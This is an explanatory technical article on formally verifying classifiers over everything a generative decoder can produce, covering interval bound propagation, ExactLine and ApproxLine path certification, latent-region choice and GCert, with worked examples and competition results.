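# Certifying Text Classifiers Against Everything a Generator Can Produce: Bounds Through Decoders and the Problem of Token-by-Token Text

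## The claim to be proved and the parts it involves

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a sample of texts that people have already labelled. Researchers in neural network verification seek a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the right label on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has examined. Such a proof is called a certificate. For images, the usual set contains every picture that differs from a given photograph by a small amount in each pixel. The right set for text is much less obvious. One option is to define it with a generative model, so that the certificate covers every sentence the model can produce from a stated range of its internal inputs.

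A simple chatbot task shows why anyone would want this. A 2018 California law makes it unlawful for a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in commercial transactions or to influence a vote. To comply, a chatbot needs a component that recognizes the question "Are you a robot?" however a user words it. Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, collected more than 2,500 phrasings of the question, such as "Am I talking to a real person or just a chatbot?", and about as many near misses, such as "Do you know about robotics?" Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, point out that full compliance would in theory require 100% accuracy, even though users can ask the question in a near-infinite number of forms.

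### Why a list of rephrasings misses so much

The obvious way to specify the forms is to list them. Two openings, "are you a" and "am I talking to a", combined with six nouns from "robot" to "real person", give a list of twelve entries. A program can prove the claim for those twelve by running the classifier on each. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this idea, certifying a sentence against a finite family of synonym swaps, changes from active to passive voice and harmless typographical edits, all declared in advance. Most earlier certificates for text also stay close to the original wording. Of the nine earlier deterministic methods that Casadio and colleagues tabulate, five cover edits to characters or words, and the other four cover small balls around the vectors that represent the words.

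A study by Gros and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much even an unusually thorough list misses. They wrote a grammar with over 150 rules for the question and extended it with answers from 34 people they surveyed, so that it could recognise more than 100,000 different strings. Then they asked 31 other crowd workers for new examples. The grammar caught 47.6% of the new phrasings that did ask the question, while BERT, a pretrained language model that they had fine-tuned on the dataset, caught 93.7%. The survey had encouraged creative phrasings, so the grammar would probably miss fewer of those from everyday users. It missed so many because swapping words keeps a sentence's structure, and people change the structure too. BERT's higher score doesn't prove that it catches every phrasing, and its confident mistakes included "r u an machine".

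A generator offers a different kind of description. Some models learn to compress a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and to rebuild the sentence from it. If training goes well, nearby vectors produce sentences with similar meanings, so a ball around the vector for "Are you a robot?" may contain rephrasings that no one thought to list. The ball contains infinitely many points, but a centre and a radius are enough to specify it. The idea has already worked for pictures. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) took a photograph of a head and its mirror image, found the vector for each, and used the straight line between the two vectors to describe the head turning, which no rule about pixels could do.

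### The parts and their names

The classifier, *f*, computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. An encoder, *E*, maps a sentence *x* to a latent vector *z*, and a decoder, *G*, maps a latent vector back to a sentence, with *G*(*E*(*x*)) close to *x*. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses such a pair called SONAR, a multilingual model with about a billion parameters. The latent region, *Z*, is the set of latent vectors that the certificate has to cover. Only *G*, *Z* and *f* appear in the final claim. The encoder helps to place *Z* by giving the latent vector of a known sentence.

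Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a vector called a token embedding; a sentence embedding is one vector for a whole sentence. At each step, a text decoder computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit, while sampled decoding converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. Greedy decoding makes *G* an ordinary function, because the same *z* always gives the same sentence. With sampling, *G*(*z*) is random, so a claim about it must concern either every possible sentence or the probability of a good one. The rest of this section assumes greedy decoding.

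### The property, and two claims that resemble it

With the parts in place, the claim takes one line:

for every *z* in *Z*, *f*(*G*(*z*)) = *y*,

where *y* is the correct label, here "the user is asking whether this is a machine". Verifiers usually work with an equivalent statement about scores. Define the margin at *z* as the score of *y* minus the highest score of any other label, computed on the sentence *G*(*z*). The property holds exactly when the margin is positive everywhere in *Z*. The decoder followed by the classifier counts as a single function, the composed network.

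The statement covers only the sentences that *G* produces from *Z*. If no point of *Z* decodes to "r u an machine", the certificate does not cover that phrasing. If some point of *Z* decodes to a question about the weather, a valid proof shows that the classifier misclassifies that question. Neither problem is a flaw in the proof, so no verifier will report it.

People often settle for less than "every *z*", sometimes without noticing. One weaker claim is that a large fraction of *Z* passes. Mirman and colleagues can prove claims of this type, for instance that a classifier detects the desired attribute on at least 95% of the points along a line. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates something similar for real text. It adds random noise to a sentence's latent code, decodes the result, queries the classifier, and searches for the largest noise level at which the label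 stays the same with probability at least, say, 0.7. Up to three in ten decoded sentences could then receive a different label, and the noise level is itself estimated from samples. Even a proven fraction depends on how one draws points from *Z*, and users do not choose their words by drawing latent vectors at random.

The other substitute for a proof is a failed search for counterexamples. Zinkovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning to search the latent neighbourhood of a sentence for paraphrases that make an image-segmentation model fail. Finding a single *z* with the wrong label refutes a claim about all of them, but a failed search shows very little. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to be wrong at chosen points and right on nearly everything around them. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, a standard method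 that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most lowers the correct label's score. With 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and a second suite of attacks, they failed to find 206 of the 260 planted errors. In the two networks where they measured it, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, while the search region extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction.

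Good test scores are even weaker evidence. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrail classifiers, which screen text for a language model, on toxicity detection. The classifiers scored well on the usual metrics, but the verifier found a violating point in every configuration of boxes that the team drew around the internal representations of known harmful prompts. Such a point may not correspond to any real prompt because of the embedding gap, the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is supposed to represent.

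### What a verifier promises

A verifier takes a network, a region and a property, and returns "proved", "refuted" (ideally with a counterexample) or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property, and complete if it always proves a true one, given enough time. Soundness is essential because a certificate from an unsound verifier doesn't guarantee that the property holds. Incompleteness is more acceptable, since it only wastes effort when the verifier returns "unknown" for a true property.

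The condition "given enough time" matters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60,000 image-robustness problems on which the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, reached its 1,000-second limit 2,994 times.

A sound verification method can also be implemented incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN and another well-known tool, NeuralSAT, returned "proved" on networks with planted errors. Both tools used a library that assumed, without warning, that two settings of a pooling layer were equal; its developers have since fixed it. The 2026 competition deducted 150 points for an incorrect result and awarded 10 for a correct one. It recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 86 of them on the benchmark that contains the robot-question classifier, and one for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164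 problems. These counts also include refutations without a valid counterexample. Rounding can cause errors too. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network computes with finite precision, so a margin very close to zero can change sign between the two. Anyone judging a certificate should therefore ask which version of which tool produced it, whether a second tool agrees, and how far above zero the smallest margin lies.

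### Interval arithmetic on a small example

Bound propagation is the standard method in the field. It computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every value the inputs can produce. The simplest such set is a box, which gives each coordinate a lower and an upper bound. Boxes are propagated through a network using interval arithmetic, and affine and ReLU layers are enough to show how. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums them and adds a constant. A ReLU replaces each value *x* with max(*x*, 0).

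Suppose *Z* is a box with two latent coordinates, *z*₁ between 5 and 10 and *z*₂ between 20 and 30. The first unit of the affine layer computes 3*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, an example from Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Its output ranges from 3·5 + 2·20 = 55 to 3·10 + 2·30 = 90. The second unit computes 3*z*₁ − 2*z*₂ + 20. Because *z*₂ has a negative weight here, its upper bound gives the smallest output, 3·5 − 2·30 + 20 = −25, and its lower bound gives the largest, 3·10 − 2·20 + 20 = 10. A ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so we only need to apply it to the ends of each interval. The first interval stays at [55, 90] and the second becomes [0, 10].

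Let *u* and *v* be the two results, and let the margin be *u* − 4*v*. The margin is at least 55 − 4·10 = 15, which is positive, so a few multiplications prove that the property holds at all of the infinitely many points in the box.

If the margin is instead *u* − 6*v*, the same calculation gives 55 − 60 = −5, and the verifier has to return "unknown". The property is nevertheless true, since the real minimum is 10, at *z*₁ = 10 and *z*₂ = 20. The method is therefore incomplete, although it is sound. The bound is too low because *u* reaches 55 only when *z*₁ is 5, while *v* reaches 10 only when *z*₁ is 10, and the boxes do not record that both depend on the same *z*₁. Albarghouthi's simplest example of this is *x* − *x*, which is always zero but for which interval arithmetic, with *x* in [0, 1], returns [−1, 1].

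Splitting the region in two fixes the example. For *z*₁ between 5 and 7.5, *u* is at least 55 and *v* at most 2.5, so the margin is at least 40. For *z*₁ between 7.5 and 10, *u* is at least 62.5 and *v* at most 10, so the margin is at least 2.5. Both halves pass, and together they cover *Z*. Systematically splitting the input region, or the two cases of a ReLU, is called branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools of 2026 combine it with bounds that are linear functions of the input, which keep some of the shared dependence that boxes lose. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

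The arithmetic is the same whether a layer belongs to the decoder or to the classifier. To prove the property, it is enough to show that *G* sends all of *Z* into some set *S* and that *f* returns *y* on all of *S*. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of this form, with an image generator joined to a classifier of handwritten digits and a ball in latent space as the region. Six tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and refuting 8. The benchmark with the robot-question classifier and a medical one consisted of 1,080 boxes of sentence embeddings. The top two tools settled every box within the limit of 20 seconds each, proving 418 and refuting 662. Those text classifiers are tiny, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units, and the benchmark has no decoder.

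### Four things to have before starting

This kind of certificate requires a generator, a region, a classifier and a verifier. All four should be frozen before the proof begins, because a change to any one can void it. Freezing the generator means fixing the decoder's weights, decoding rule and maximum length. A hosted model that returns only text will not work, because bound propagation has to pass through the model's layers. The region must be defined explicitly, for instance by a centre and a radius or by the two ends of a line, and there should be some evidence that it contains the rephrasings people use.

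The classifier comes with a target label, which needs careful definition. Gros and colleagues marked "are you a nice robot?" as ambiguous, since the user may already know they are talking to a robot and be asking whether it is nice. Casadio and colleagues merged the ambiguous cases with the positive ones, preferring a needless disclosure to a missed one. If the classifier splits text into tokens differently from the generator, the composed network also includes the conversion between the two, and the proof has to cover it. The verifier must support every operation in the composed network. The competition's standard formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties, make it fairly easy to try several tools on the same problem, and the 2026 version of VNN-LIB lets one specification refer to more than one network.

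## Bounding every image on a path through a decoder

The turning head above comes from ApproxLine, a verifier that Mirman and colleagues described in a 2020 preprint. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presented it at PLDI, a programming languages conference, under the name GenProve. The name ApproxLine and all the figures below come from the preprint. ApproxLine accepts only straight line segments as latent regions, but it gives very tight bounds on decoders with tens of thousands of neurons, where most other methods of the time gave none.

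### The claim for a turning head

The encoder maps a photograph of a face and its mirror image to two latent vectors, *e*₁ and *e*₂. The region *Z* is the line segment between them, which contains every point *e*₁ + α(*e*₂ − *e*₁) with α between 0 and 1. If the decoder is well trained, decoding these points in order gives a sequence of images in which the face turns from one side to the other.

The classifier has 40 outputs, one for each attribute, such as "bald" or "young". It detects an attribute when its output is positive. None of the attributes describes which way the head faces, so all 40 predictions should stay the same along the segment. For each attribute, one can ask whether the prediction is correct at every point, or at what fraction of the points it is correct.

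A reader who trusts either the decoder or the detector can treat the result as a test of the other. For a reader who trusts neither, the result only shows how far the two agree. There is also a small gap at the ends of the path. At *e*₁, for example, the decoder returns a reconstruction of the original photograph, and the certificate covers the reconstruction. If the decoder has smoothed away some stubble, the face with stubble is outside the certified set.

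### Why a single convex set fails

Suppose a decoder draws a single white dot on a black background, and a latent path moves the dot from the left edge to the right. Averaging the first and last pictures pixel by pixel gives a picture with two grey dots, which the decoder never draws. A classifier that counts dots can misclassify this average even if it is right on every decoded picture.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Boxes are convex, and so are zonotopes, which are boxes that a linear map has stretched, sheared or flattened, so that their shape can reflect how two coordinates rise together. Any convex set that contains the first and last pictures also contains their average. This is true even of the convex hull, the smallest convex set around all the decoded pictures, so a tighter convex shape does not help. For the head, the average looks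 like a double exposure of two faces pointing in opposite directions. If the detector gives the wrong answer on that picture, a verifier that covers the whole path with one convex set has to return "unknown", however good the detector is on real faces.

Bounds that are linear functions of the latent position also cannot exclude the average of the two end pictures. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2 at one end of the path and 0.8 at the other. A linear lower bound is at most 0.2 and 0.8 at those ends, so it is at most 0.5 halfway along. Likewise, a linear upper bound is at least 0.5 there. This holds for every pixel, so the average picture always fits between the bounds at the midpoint. Mirman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about PROVEN, a 2018 method that derives probabilities from linear bounds, arguing that its lower bound on the passing fraction would be zero.

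The verifier can avoid this problem by splitting the path into short segments and giving each its own convex set, because each set then contains only blends of nearly identical images. Branch and bound splits the path this way, which is presumably how six tools solved every problem in the 2026 competition's generator benchmark.

*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) uses convex sets called zonotopes to enclose products of the decoder's derivatives instead of its output images. This gives an upper bound *L* on the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the furthest its output can move per unit of movement in latent space. If a classifier is right on every image within distance *r* of *G*(*z*), it is therefore right on every image the decoder produces from latent points within *r*/*L* of *z*.

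### Cutting the path where the network bends

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, avoid the average picture by following the path itself through the network. Their algorithm, ExactLine, cuts an input segment into pieces on each of which the network is affine. An affine map keeps each piece straight and preserves ratios along it, so the outputs at the two ends of a piece determine the output at every point between them.

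Affine layers, including convolutions, require no cuts. At a ReLU layer, ExactLine finds where each coordinate changes sign along the piece. If a coordinate goes from *q* at one end to *r* at the other, and the two have opposite signs, it reaches zero at the fraction *q*/(*q* − *r*) of the way along. The ReLU passes the value unchanged on one side of that point and returns zero on the other. ExactLine sorts these points for all the coordinates and cuts the piece at each. Every new piece is then an input segment for the next layer.

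Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy loan model whose two inputs are an applicant's age and income in thousands of dollars. The applicant is 20 and earns 30, and expects to move steadily to an age of 30 and an income of 50. Before the ReLU, the first unit goes from −1 to 2 and the second from 4 to −2. The first crosses zero a third of the way along the path and the second two thirds of the way, so the path has three pieces. The outputs at the ends of these pieces are (0, 4), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 0). These four points determine the model's exact output at any moment in the ten years.

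Checking sample points along a line does not guarantee anything about the points between them. On a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a "weak left" region. A plot of sampled points along the same line had missed it.

The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. Within one piece, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it can change sign at most once. A layer of *d* ReLUs therefore splits one piece into at most *d* + 1 pieces, and *l* such layers can produce on the order of *d*<sup>*l*</sup> pieces, which is polynomial in the network's width but exponential in its depth.

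The actual number of pieces is far lower because most units keep the same sign along the whole path. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces on lines from a black image to test images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Three convolutional classifiers produced 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces on average. The algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Networks trained to resist adversarial inputs had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input, so such training also reduces the computation needed to certify a classifier.

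ExactLine requires a piecewise-linear network. It can handle layers such as max-pooling, but a decoder with a smooth function such as a sigmoid needs another method at that layer.

### Why decoders produce more pieces

A classifier can give nearly the same scores to a long run of images, but a decoder must produce each one, so its output has to bend through pixel space as the head turns. Mirman and colleagues expect better decoders to produce more linear pieces, and suggest thinking of the number of pieces as a model's "generative resolution". The first two layers of their face decoder have 400 and 2,048 ReLUs, which alone could, in the worst case, cut the segment into 401 × 2,049 = 821,649 pieces.

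The verifier usually runs out of memory before it runs out of time, because it has to store a full activation vector for the endpoint of every piece. For a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, that vector has 12,288 numbers, so 100,000 endpoints take about 5 gigabytes in single precision, and the team's graphics card had 12 gigabytes.

ApproxLine saves memory by following most of the path exactly and replacing some of the shortest pieces with boxes. It keeps a list of segments and boxes, each with a weight, and goes through the network as follows:

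1. Start with one segment, from *e*₁ to *e*₂, with weight 1.
2. At an affine layer, apply the layer to both ends of each segment, and use interval arithmetic on each box.
3. At a ReLU layer, cut each segment wherever a coordinate crosses zero, and divide its weight in proportion to the lengths of the new pieces. For a box, apply the ReLU to the ends of each interval.
4. Before each convolutional layer, merge runs of short neighbouring segments into boxes. Each box receives the total weight of the segments it replaces.
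5. After the last layer, compare every segment and box with the classifier's decision boundary.

Two settings, *p* and *k*, control the merging. The verifier merges nothing on chains with 1,000 or fewer endpoints. On a longer chain with *t* endpoints, it starts at one end and encloses each segment in a box. It stops when it has passed *t*/*k* endpoints or reaches a segment longer than the *p*-th percentile for the chain. Then it merges the boxes from that run into one, skips a segment and starts again. The experiments on faces used *p* = 0.02, which allows only the shortest 2% of segments into boxes at each round. Long segments are poor candidates because a box around a long diagonal line is mostly empty space, and interval arithmetic enlarges that space at later layers.

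Merging keeps the verifier sound because each box contains every segment it replaces, and interval arithmetic keeps every point that a layer can produce. The list still covers the whole path. With *p* = 0, the method performs the same computation as ExactLine, while putting the initial segment in a box turns it into ordinary interval arithmetic.

### A worked example

Mirman and colleagues give a two-coordinate example that can be checked by hand. A decoder has already mapped the latent segment to a chain of four straight pieces, which runs from (1, 2) through (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5) and (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2). Each piece is weighted by the share of the latent segment that the decoder maps to it, and the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

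The classifier is a ReLU layer followed by an affine layer. If *a* and *b* are the two coordinates after the ReLU, the correct label scores 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* and the other label scores *a* − 0.25*b*. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a margin of 0.75*b* − 0.5*a*.

The first piece crosses zero in its first coordinate halfway along, at (0, 2.5), and the third does so at (0, 4). The verifier cuts both there and gives each half a weight of 0.1. The ReLU then moves every point with a negative first coordinate onto the vertical axis. Six pieces result:

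| Piece after the ReLU | Weight | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 | 1.875 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 | 2.25 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 | 2.625 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 | 2.875 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 | −0.25 |

An exact method would keep all six segments. ApproxLine encloses the first five, which are short and close together, in a box with *a* between 0 and 1 and *b* between 2 and 4.5. (The merging rule above would not apply to a chain this small, but the example ignores that.) The box has weight 0.6, the sum of the five segments' weights. The verifier now stores four points instead of seven: two corners of the box and the two ends of the remaining segment.

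Interval arithmetic shows that the classifier returns the correct label everywhere in the box, where the correct label scores at least 0.5·0 + 0.5·2 = 1 and the other label scores at most 1 − 0.25·2 = 0.5. The remaining segment does not pass as a whole, because at its far end the correct label scores 2.75 and the other scores 3. Counting only the pieces that pass as a whole gives a lower bound of 0.6, so the classifier is certain to return the correct label on at least 60% of the latent segment.

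This simple count excludes a segment that mostly passes. The margin falls linearly along the segment from 2.875 to −0.25, reaching zero after 2.875/3.125 = 92% of the length. The corresponding latent points are evenly spread along the segment, so exactly 92% of its weight passes. The true fraction is 0.6 + 0.4·0.92 = 0.968.

The full method makes this finer cut, and its lower and upper bounds are both 0.968. Replacing five of the six pieces with a box loses no precision because the whole box lies on the correct side of the boundary. With a single box around all six, the correct label would score between 1 and 4 and the other label between −1.125 and 3. These ranges overlap, so the verifier could only bound the fraction between 0 and 1.

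### How the weights give a guaranteed fraction

A proof for every point on the path can show separately that the decoder maps the whole path into a set *S* of pictures and that the classifier is right on all of *S*. This separation doesn't work for fractions of the path. If 95% of the path lands in *S* and the classifier is right on 95% of *S* by volume, most of the path might still lie in the small part of *S* where the classifier is wrong. ApproxLine avoids this problem by carrying the weights through every layer and comparing them with the decision boundary only at the end.

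At the end, the verifier knows how the weight of each segment is spread, so it can cut the segment at the boundary and count the part that passes. Let *e* be the total for all the segments. Inside a box the weight could lie anywhere, and the verifier has to allow for both extremes:

lower bound = *e* + the weight of all boxes that lie entirely on the correct side,

upper bound = *e* + the weight of all boxes that touch the correct side.

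The gap between the two bounds equals the total weight of the boxes that straddle the boundary, so boxes elsewhere can be as coarse as one likes. Neither bound has a confidence level, because the method doesn't use sampling.

The fraction depends on how the path is measured. In the example, the first piece of the original chain is about 2.2 units long and the second is 0.5, yet both have weight 0.2 because each corresponds to a fifth of the latent segment. A decoder might produce all the profile views of a head in a short stretch of latent space and nearly frontal views in the rest. Mistakes on profiles would then hardly lower the fraction, even if profiles are common in the pictures the classifier will be used on. A proof for every point doesn't have this weakness. The fraction is also unrelated to the randomness of a text decoder that samples its tokens, because the image decoder always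 produces the same picture from the same point.

### Results on celebrity faces

Mirman and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. They trained autoencoders (encoder and decoder pairs) with 32 or 64 latent dimensions. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676.

For the main comparison, they drew 100 pairs of photographs with the same attribute labels. For each pair, they bounded the fraction of the segment on which the detector's answers matched those at the first end, averaged over the attributes. Each method had 60 seconds. If a method ran out of time or memory, they recorded its bounds as [0, 1], which are always correct but uninformative.

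ApproxLine's upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and it took less than 30 seconds. Exact propagation often ran out of memory. HZono, a method based on zonotopes, was the fastest but proved nothing. Ordinary sampling, which decodes random points on the segment and computes a confidence interval from the share that pass, often ran out of time.

This comparison makes sampling look worse than it is. The team required an interval no wider than 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. By the standard binomial formulas, this takes about 5,000 pictures if they all pass, but about 3.8 million if half of them do. An interval ten times as wide would be good enough for many purposes and would need only about 38,000 pictures if half pass. But the scoring rule still counted a run as [0, 1] if it had only reached that wider interval when time ran out. ApproxLine's lasting advantage is that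 it can prove a claim for every point, which no number of samples can do.

Two more precise zonotope methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, needed too much memory for the face networks, so the team compared them on MNIST handwritten digits with a smaller decoder. (The main text gives its size as 74,128 neurons, the same as the face decoder, but the layers in the appendix add up to 14,512.) Neither method proved anything on 100 pairs of digits. Exact propagation now had enough memory and succeeded, though it took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. The argument about average pictures predicts the zonotope methods' failure, but zonotopes also lose precision at ReLU layers, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. It would help to know how the same methods perform on a path cut into short stretches.

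For the turning head, the team compared four autoencoders using one photograph and its mirror image. In the worst case, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed correct at every point on the path. Every attribute it could not prove correct was wrong somewhere on the path, so loose bounds caused none of the failed proofs. When the team bounded fractions instead, the upper and lower bounds were less than 0.000003 apart and took between 30 and 50 seconds to compute.

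The last experiment kept the head still and added a mustache. The path ran from the code of one photograph to that code plus twice a "mustache" vector, computed from 80,000 training images. ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", kept their value along the whole path. For "NoBeard", which did change, the fraction of the path on which the classifier's answer was right lies between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

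So on about a sixth of the path, the detector no longer classified the chin as beardless. The decoder may have added some beard along with the mustache, or the detector may have mistaken the mustache for a beard. The bounds can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to look at the images. The exact segments help because each corresponds to a known stretch of the latent path. Any failing point on a segment is a real counterexample, whereas a failing point in a box may be an image the decoder never produces.

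The bounds are so narrow that rounding errors could change the last digits. A certificate also covers only one path, so the result for the turning head does not cover a second person's photograph, which would need a separate run.

### Running out of memory, and bounds of [0, 1]

When a path breaks into more pieces than the graphics card can hold, the program stops with a memory error. Mirman and colleagues started with the most precise settings that usually fit and loosened them after each error. They raised *p*, which lets longer segments into boxes, and lowered *k*, which lets each box absorb more segments. In the main comparison they multiplied *p* by 1.5 and *k* by 0.95. For the heads and the mustache they tripled *p* instead.

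If the settings become too loose, more weight ends up in boxes that straddle the decision boundary, and the bounds spread towards [0, 1]. Bounds this wide mean only that the verification was inconclusive, so they are not evidence against the classifier, and the remedy is to merge less. Narrow bounds below 1, like those for "NoBeard", show that the classifier and the decoder disagree on part of the path.

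Cutting the latent segment into, say, ten equal parts and certifying them one after another saves memory without loosening the bounds, because the GPU has to hold the pieces of only one part at a time. The average of the ten lower bounds is a valid lower bound for the whole segment, and the average of the ten upper bounds is a valid upper bound.

Regions with more dimensions than a line are much harder to handle. ExactLine is practical because a line crosses a limited number of boundaries between affine pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur compare it with an earlier exact method for full-dimensional regions, which considers every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, 2<sup>*d*</sup> of them for a layer of *d* units. A ball around a sentence's latent vector has as many dimensions as the latent space, so no finite number of line segments can fill it.

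Some later verifiers keep to latent directions. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) describes many kinds of change to an image as such directions, and its published code, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* (2023), works with both ExactLine and GenProve. Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues instead search the latent spaces of generative models that produce plans for whole regions in which every plan provably meets a specification.

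## Choosing a generator and a latent region, and checking what they cover

A latent region represents pictures or sentences only through a decoder, so a specification has to fix both the region and the decoder. A larger region covers more of what a camera or a user can produce, but it takes more computation to verify and is more likely to contain inputs that don't belong. Most practical experience with this trade-off comes from images.

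### A line, a box or a polytope

A line segment is the region that takes the least computation to verify. Yuan and colleagues, whose framework GCert uses segments, estimate that in the worst case each layer of *N* units multiplies the computation for an exact analysis by *N*<sup>2</sup> instead of 2<sup>*N*</sup>, even after allowing for the generator's extra layers. With 100 units, that is 10,000 instead of about 10<sup>30</sup>. But a segment has only one degree of freedom, so a segment along which a head turns does not cover the head turning and smiling.

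A box lets several latent coordinates vary at once. Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, tried narrow and full-dimensional boxes on image classifiers. (An LVM, or latent variable model, is a generative model with a latent space.) They trained some latent coordinates to control one property each, such as rotation. When only one of these coordinates varied, verification succeeded for many inputs over almost the coordinate's whole range. It did far worse on boxes that extended equally in every direction. With 32 coordinates, the largest half-width they could verify was 0.01, and even then fewer than 10% of the boxes passed. The coordinates roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so the codes of two unrelated pictures typically differ by about 1 in each coordinate, while a box with a half-width of 0.01 holds only faint variations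 of a single picture.

A polytope is the set of all weighted averages of chosen corner points, and it can follow a cloud of latent codes much more closely than a box. In eight dimensions, for example, the polytope whose corners are the origin and the points one unit along each axis fills only 1/40,320 of the smallest box around it, and no example supports the label in the rest of the box.

Polytopes are harder to compute and to pass to a verifier. In eight dimensions, the number of flat faces can grow with the fourth power of the number of points. Ladner and colleagues note that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express linear constraints, which a polytope needs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, was meant to remove such limits. If someone encloses the polytope in a box to suit a tool, a proof for the box also holds for the polytope, but a counterexample may lie outside the polytope, so it helps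 to know which set the tool received.

### Turning one kind of change into a segment

The turning-head path needed a photograph for each end. Sometimes the second photograph doesn't exist, for instance when the change is a particular dog lying down. Yuan and colleagues also warn that a path between two views of a face may change the person's gender on the way, and that a path from a picture to its copy rotated by 30° may pass through a rotation of 90°. GCert replaces the second photograph with a direction in latent space. This requires the generator to have two properties, which Yuan and colleagues call independence and continuity.

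Independence means that moving along a direction changes one property and leaves the others alone. GCert finds such directions from the decoder's Jacobian *J* at *z*, the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. It forms *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*, separates out a noise component and applies a singular value decomposition to the rest, which gives a set of perpendicular unit vectors. Moving *z* along each of the first few changes the picture in a different way, while moving it along the others changes almost nothing. High-resolution faces gave about 35 effective directions, and the small photographs in CIFAR10 gave only two to four. To change the eyes alone, GCert computes the directions for that part of the picture and projects them onto directions that leave the background unchanged.

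Continuity means that the distance *d* between two pictures stays within a constant factor *C* of the distance between their latent points:

*d*(*z*, *z*′)/*C* ≤ *d*(*G*(*z*), *G*(*z*′)) ≤ *C* · *d*(*z*, *z*′).

The right-hand inequality rules out sudden jumps, and the left-hand one rules out stretches where the latent point moves but the picture doesn't change. GCert encourages both properties by retraining the generator with an extra penalty. Each training step picks two latent points and a third at a random fraction of the way between them. The penalty keeps the picture generated from the third point close to the average of the other two pictures, weighted by that fraction. In pixels, that average is the double exposure described earlier, so GCert also keeps the original training objective, which pulls the picture back towards realistic ones.

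If both requirements hold, the segment from *z* to *z* + δ*s* contains every degree of one change, up to its largest permitted extent δ, and no other change. The unit vector *s* gives the direction of the change. A complete method such as ExactLine can then follow the segment through the generator and the classifier.

The mathematical case for the two requirements has gaps. The Jacobian describes the decoder only near *z*, so a direction that preserves gender there may change it farther away. Perpendicular directions may not match properties a person would name. The continuity inequality limits how fast the pictures change, but it doesn't guarantee that the segment contains every rotation between 0° and 30°.

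The case for GCert rests largely on tests. Yuan and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around each generated shape and measured the rectangle's position, angle and size. In 10,000 checks at random points, no intermediate picture had changed by more than the stated limit. However, these measurements can't establish whether a generated 3 still looks like a 3.

With ExactLine as the verifier, GCert took less than four seconds per image on small classifiers of handwritten digits. A three-layer fully connected network kept its prediction for rotations of up to 41.1° on average. A six-layer convolutional network trained on geometrically altered digits reached 90°.

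Yuan and colleagues also compared GCert with DeepG, an earlier tool that bounds the geometric formula for rotation. For rotations of up to 30° in either direction, the range of possible values for a pixel had an average width of 0.075 with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG, on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the difference to DeepG's looser bounds. But GCert's ranges would also be narrower if its generator left out some rotations, since GCert covers only what the generator can produce, while DeepG covers every true rotation.

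### Decoders that end in a curve

Many image decoders end in a sigmoid or a tanh, S-shaped functions that squeeze any number into the permitted range of pixel values. ExactLine cannot handle these functions, so GCert replaces the sigmoid with max(0, 1 − max(0, *x*)), which is 1 for negative *x*, falls in a straight line to 0 at *x* = 1 and stays there. The replacement falls where a sigmoid rises, but training can adjust the earlier weights to suit. Yuan and colleagues report that the change does not harm the generator. However, it creates a new decoder, so measurements of what the old decoder could produce no longer apply.

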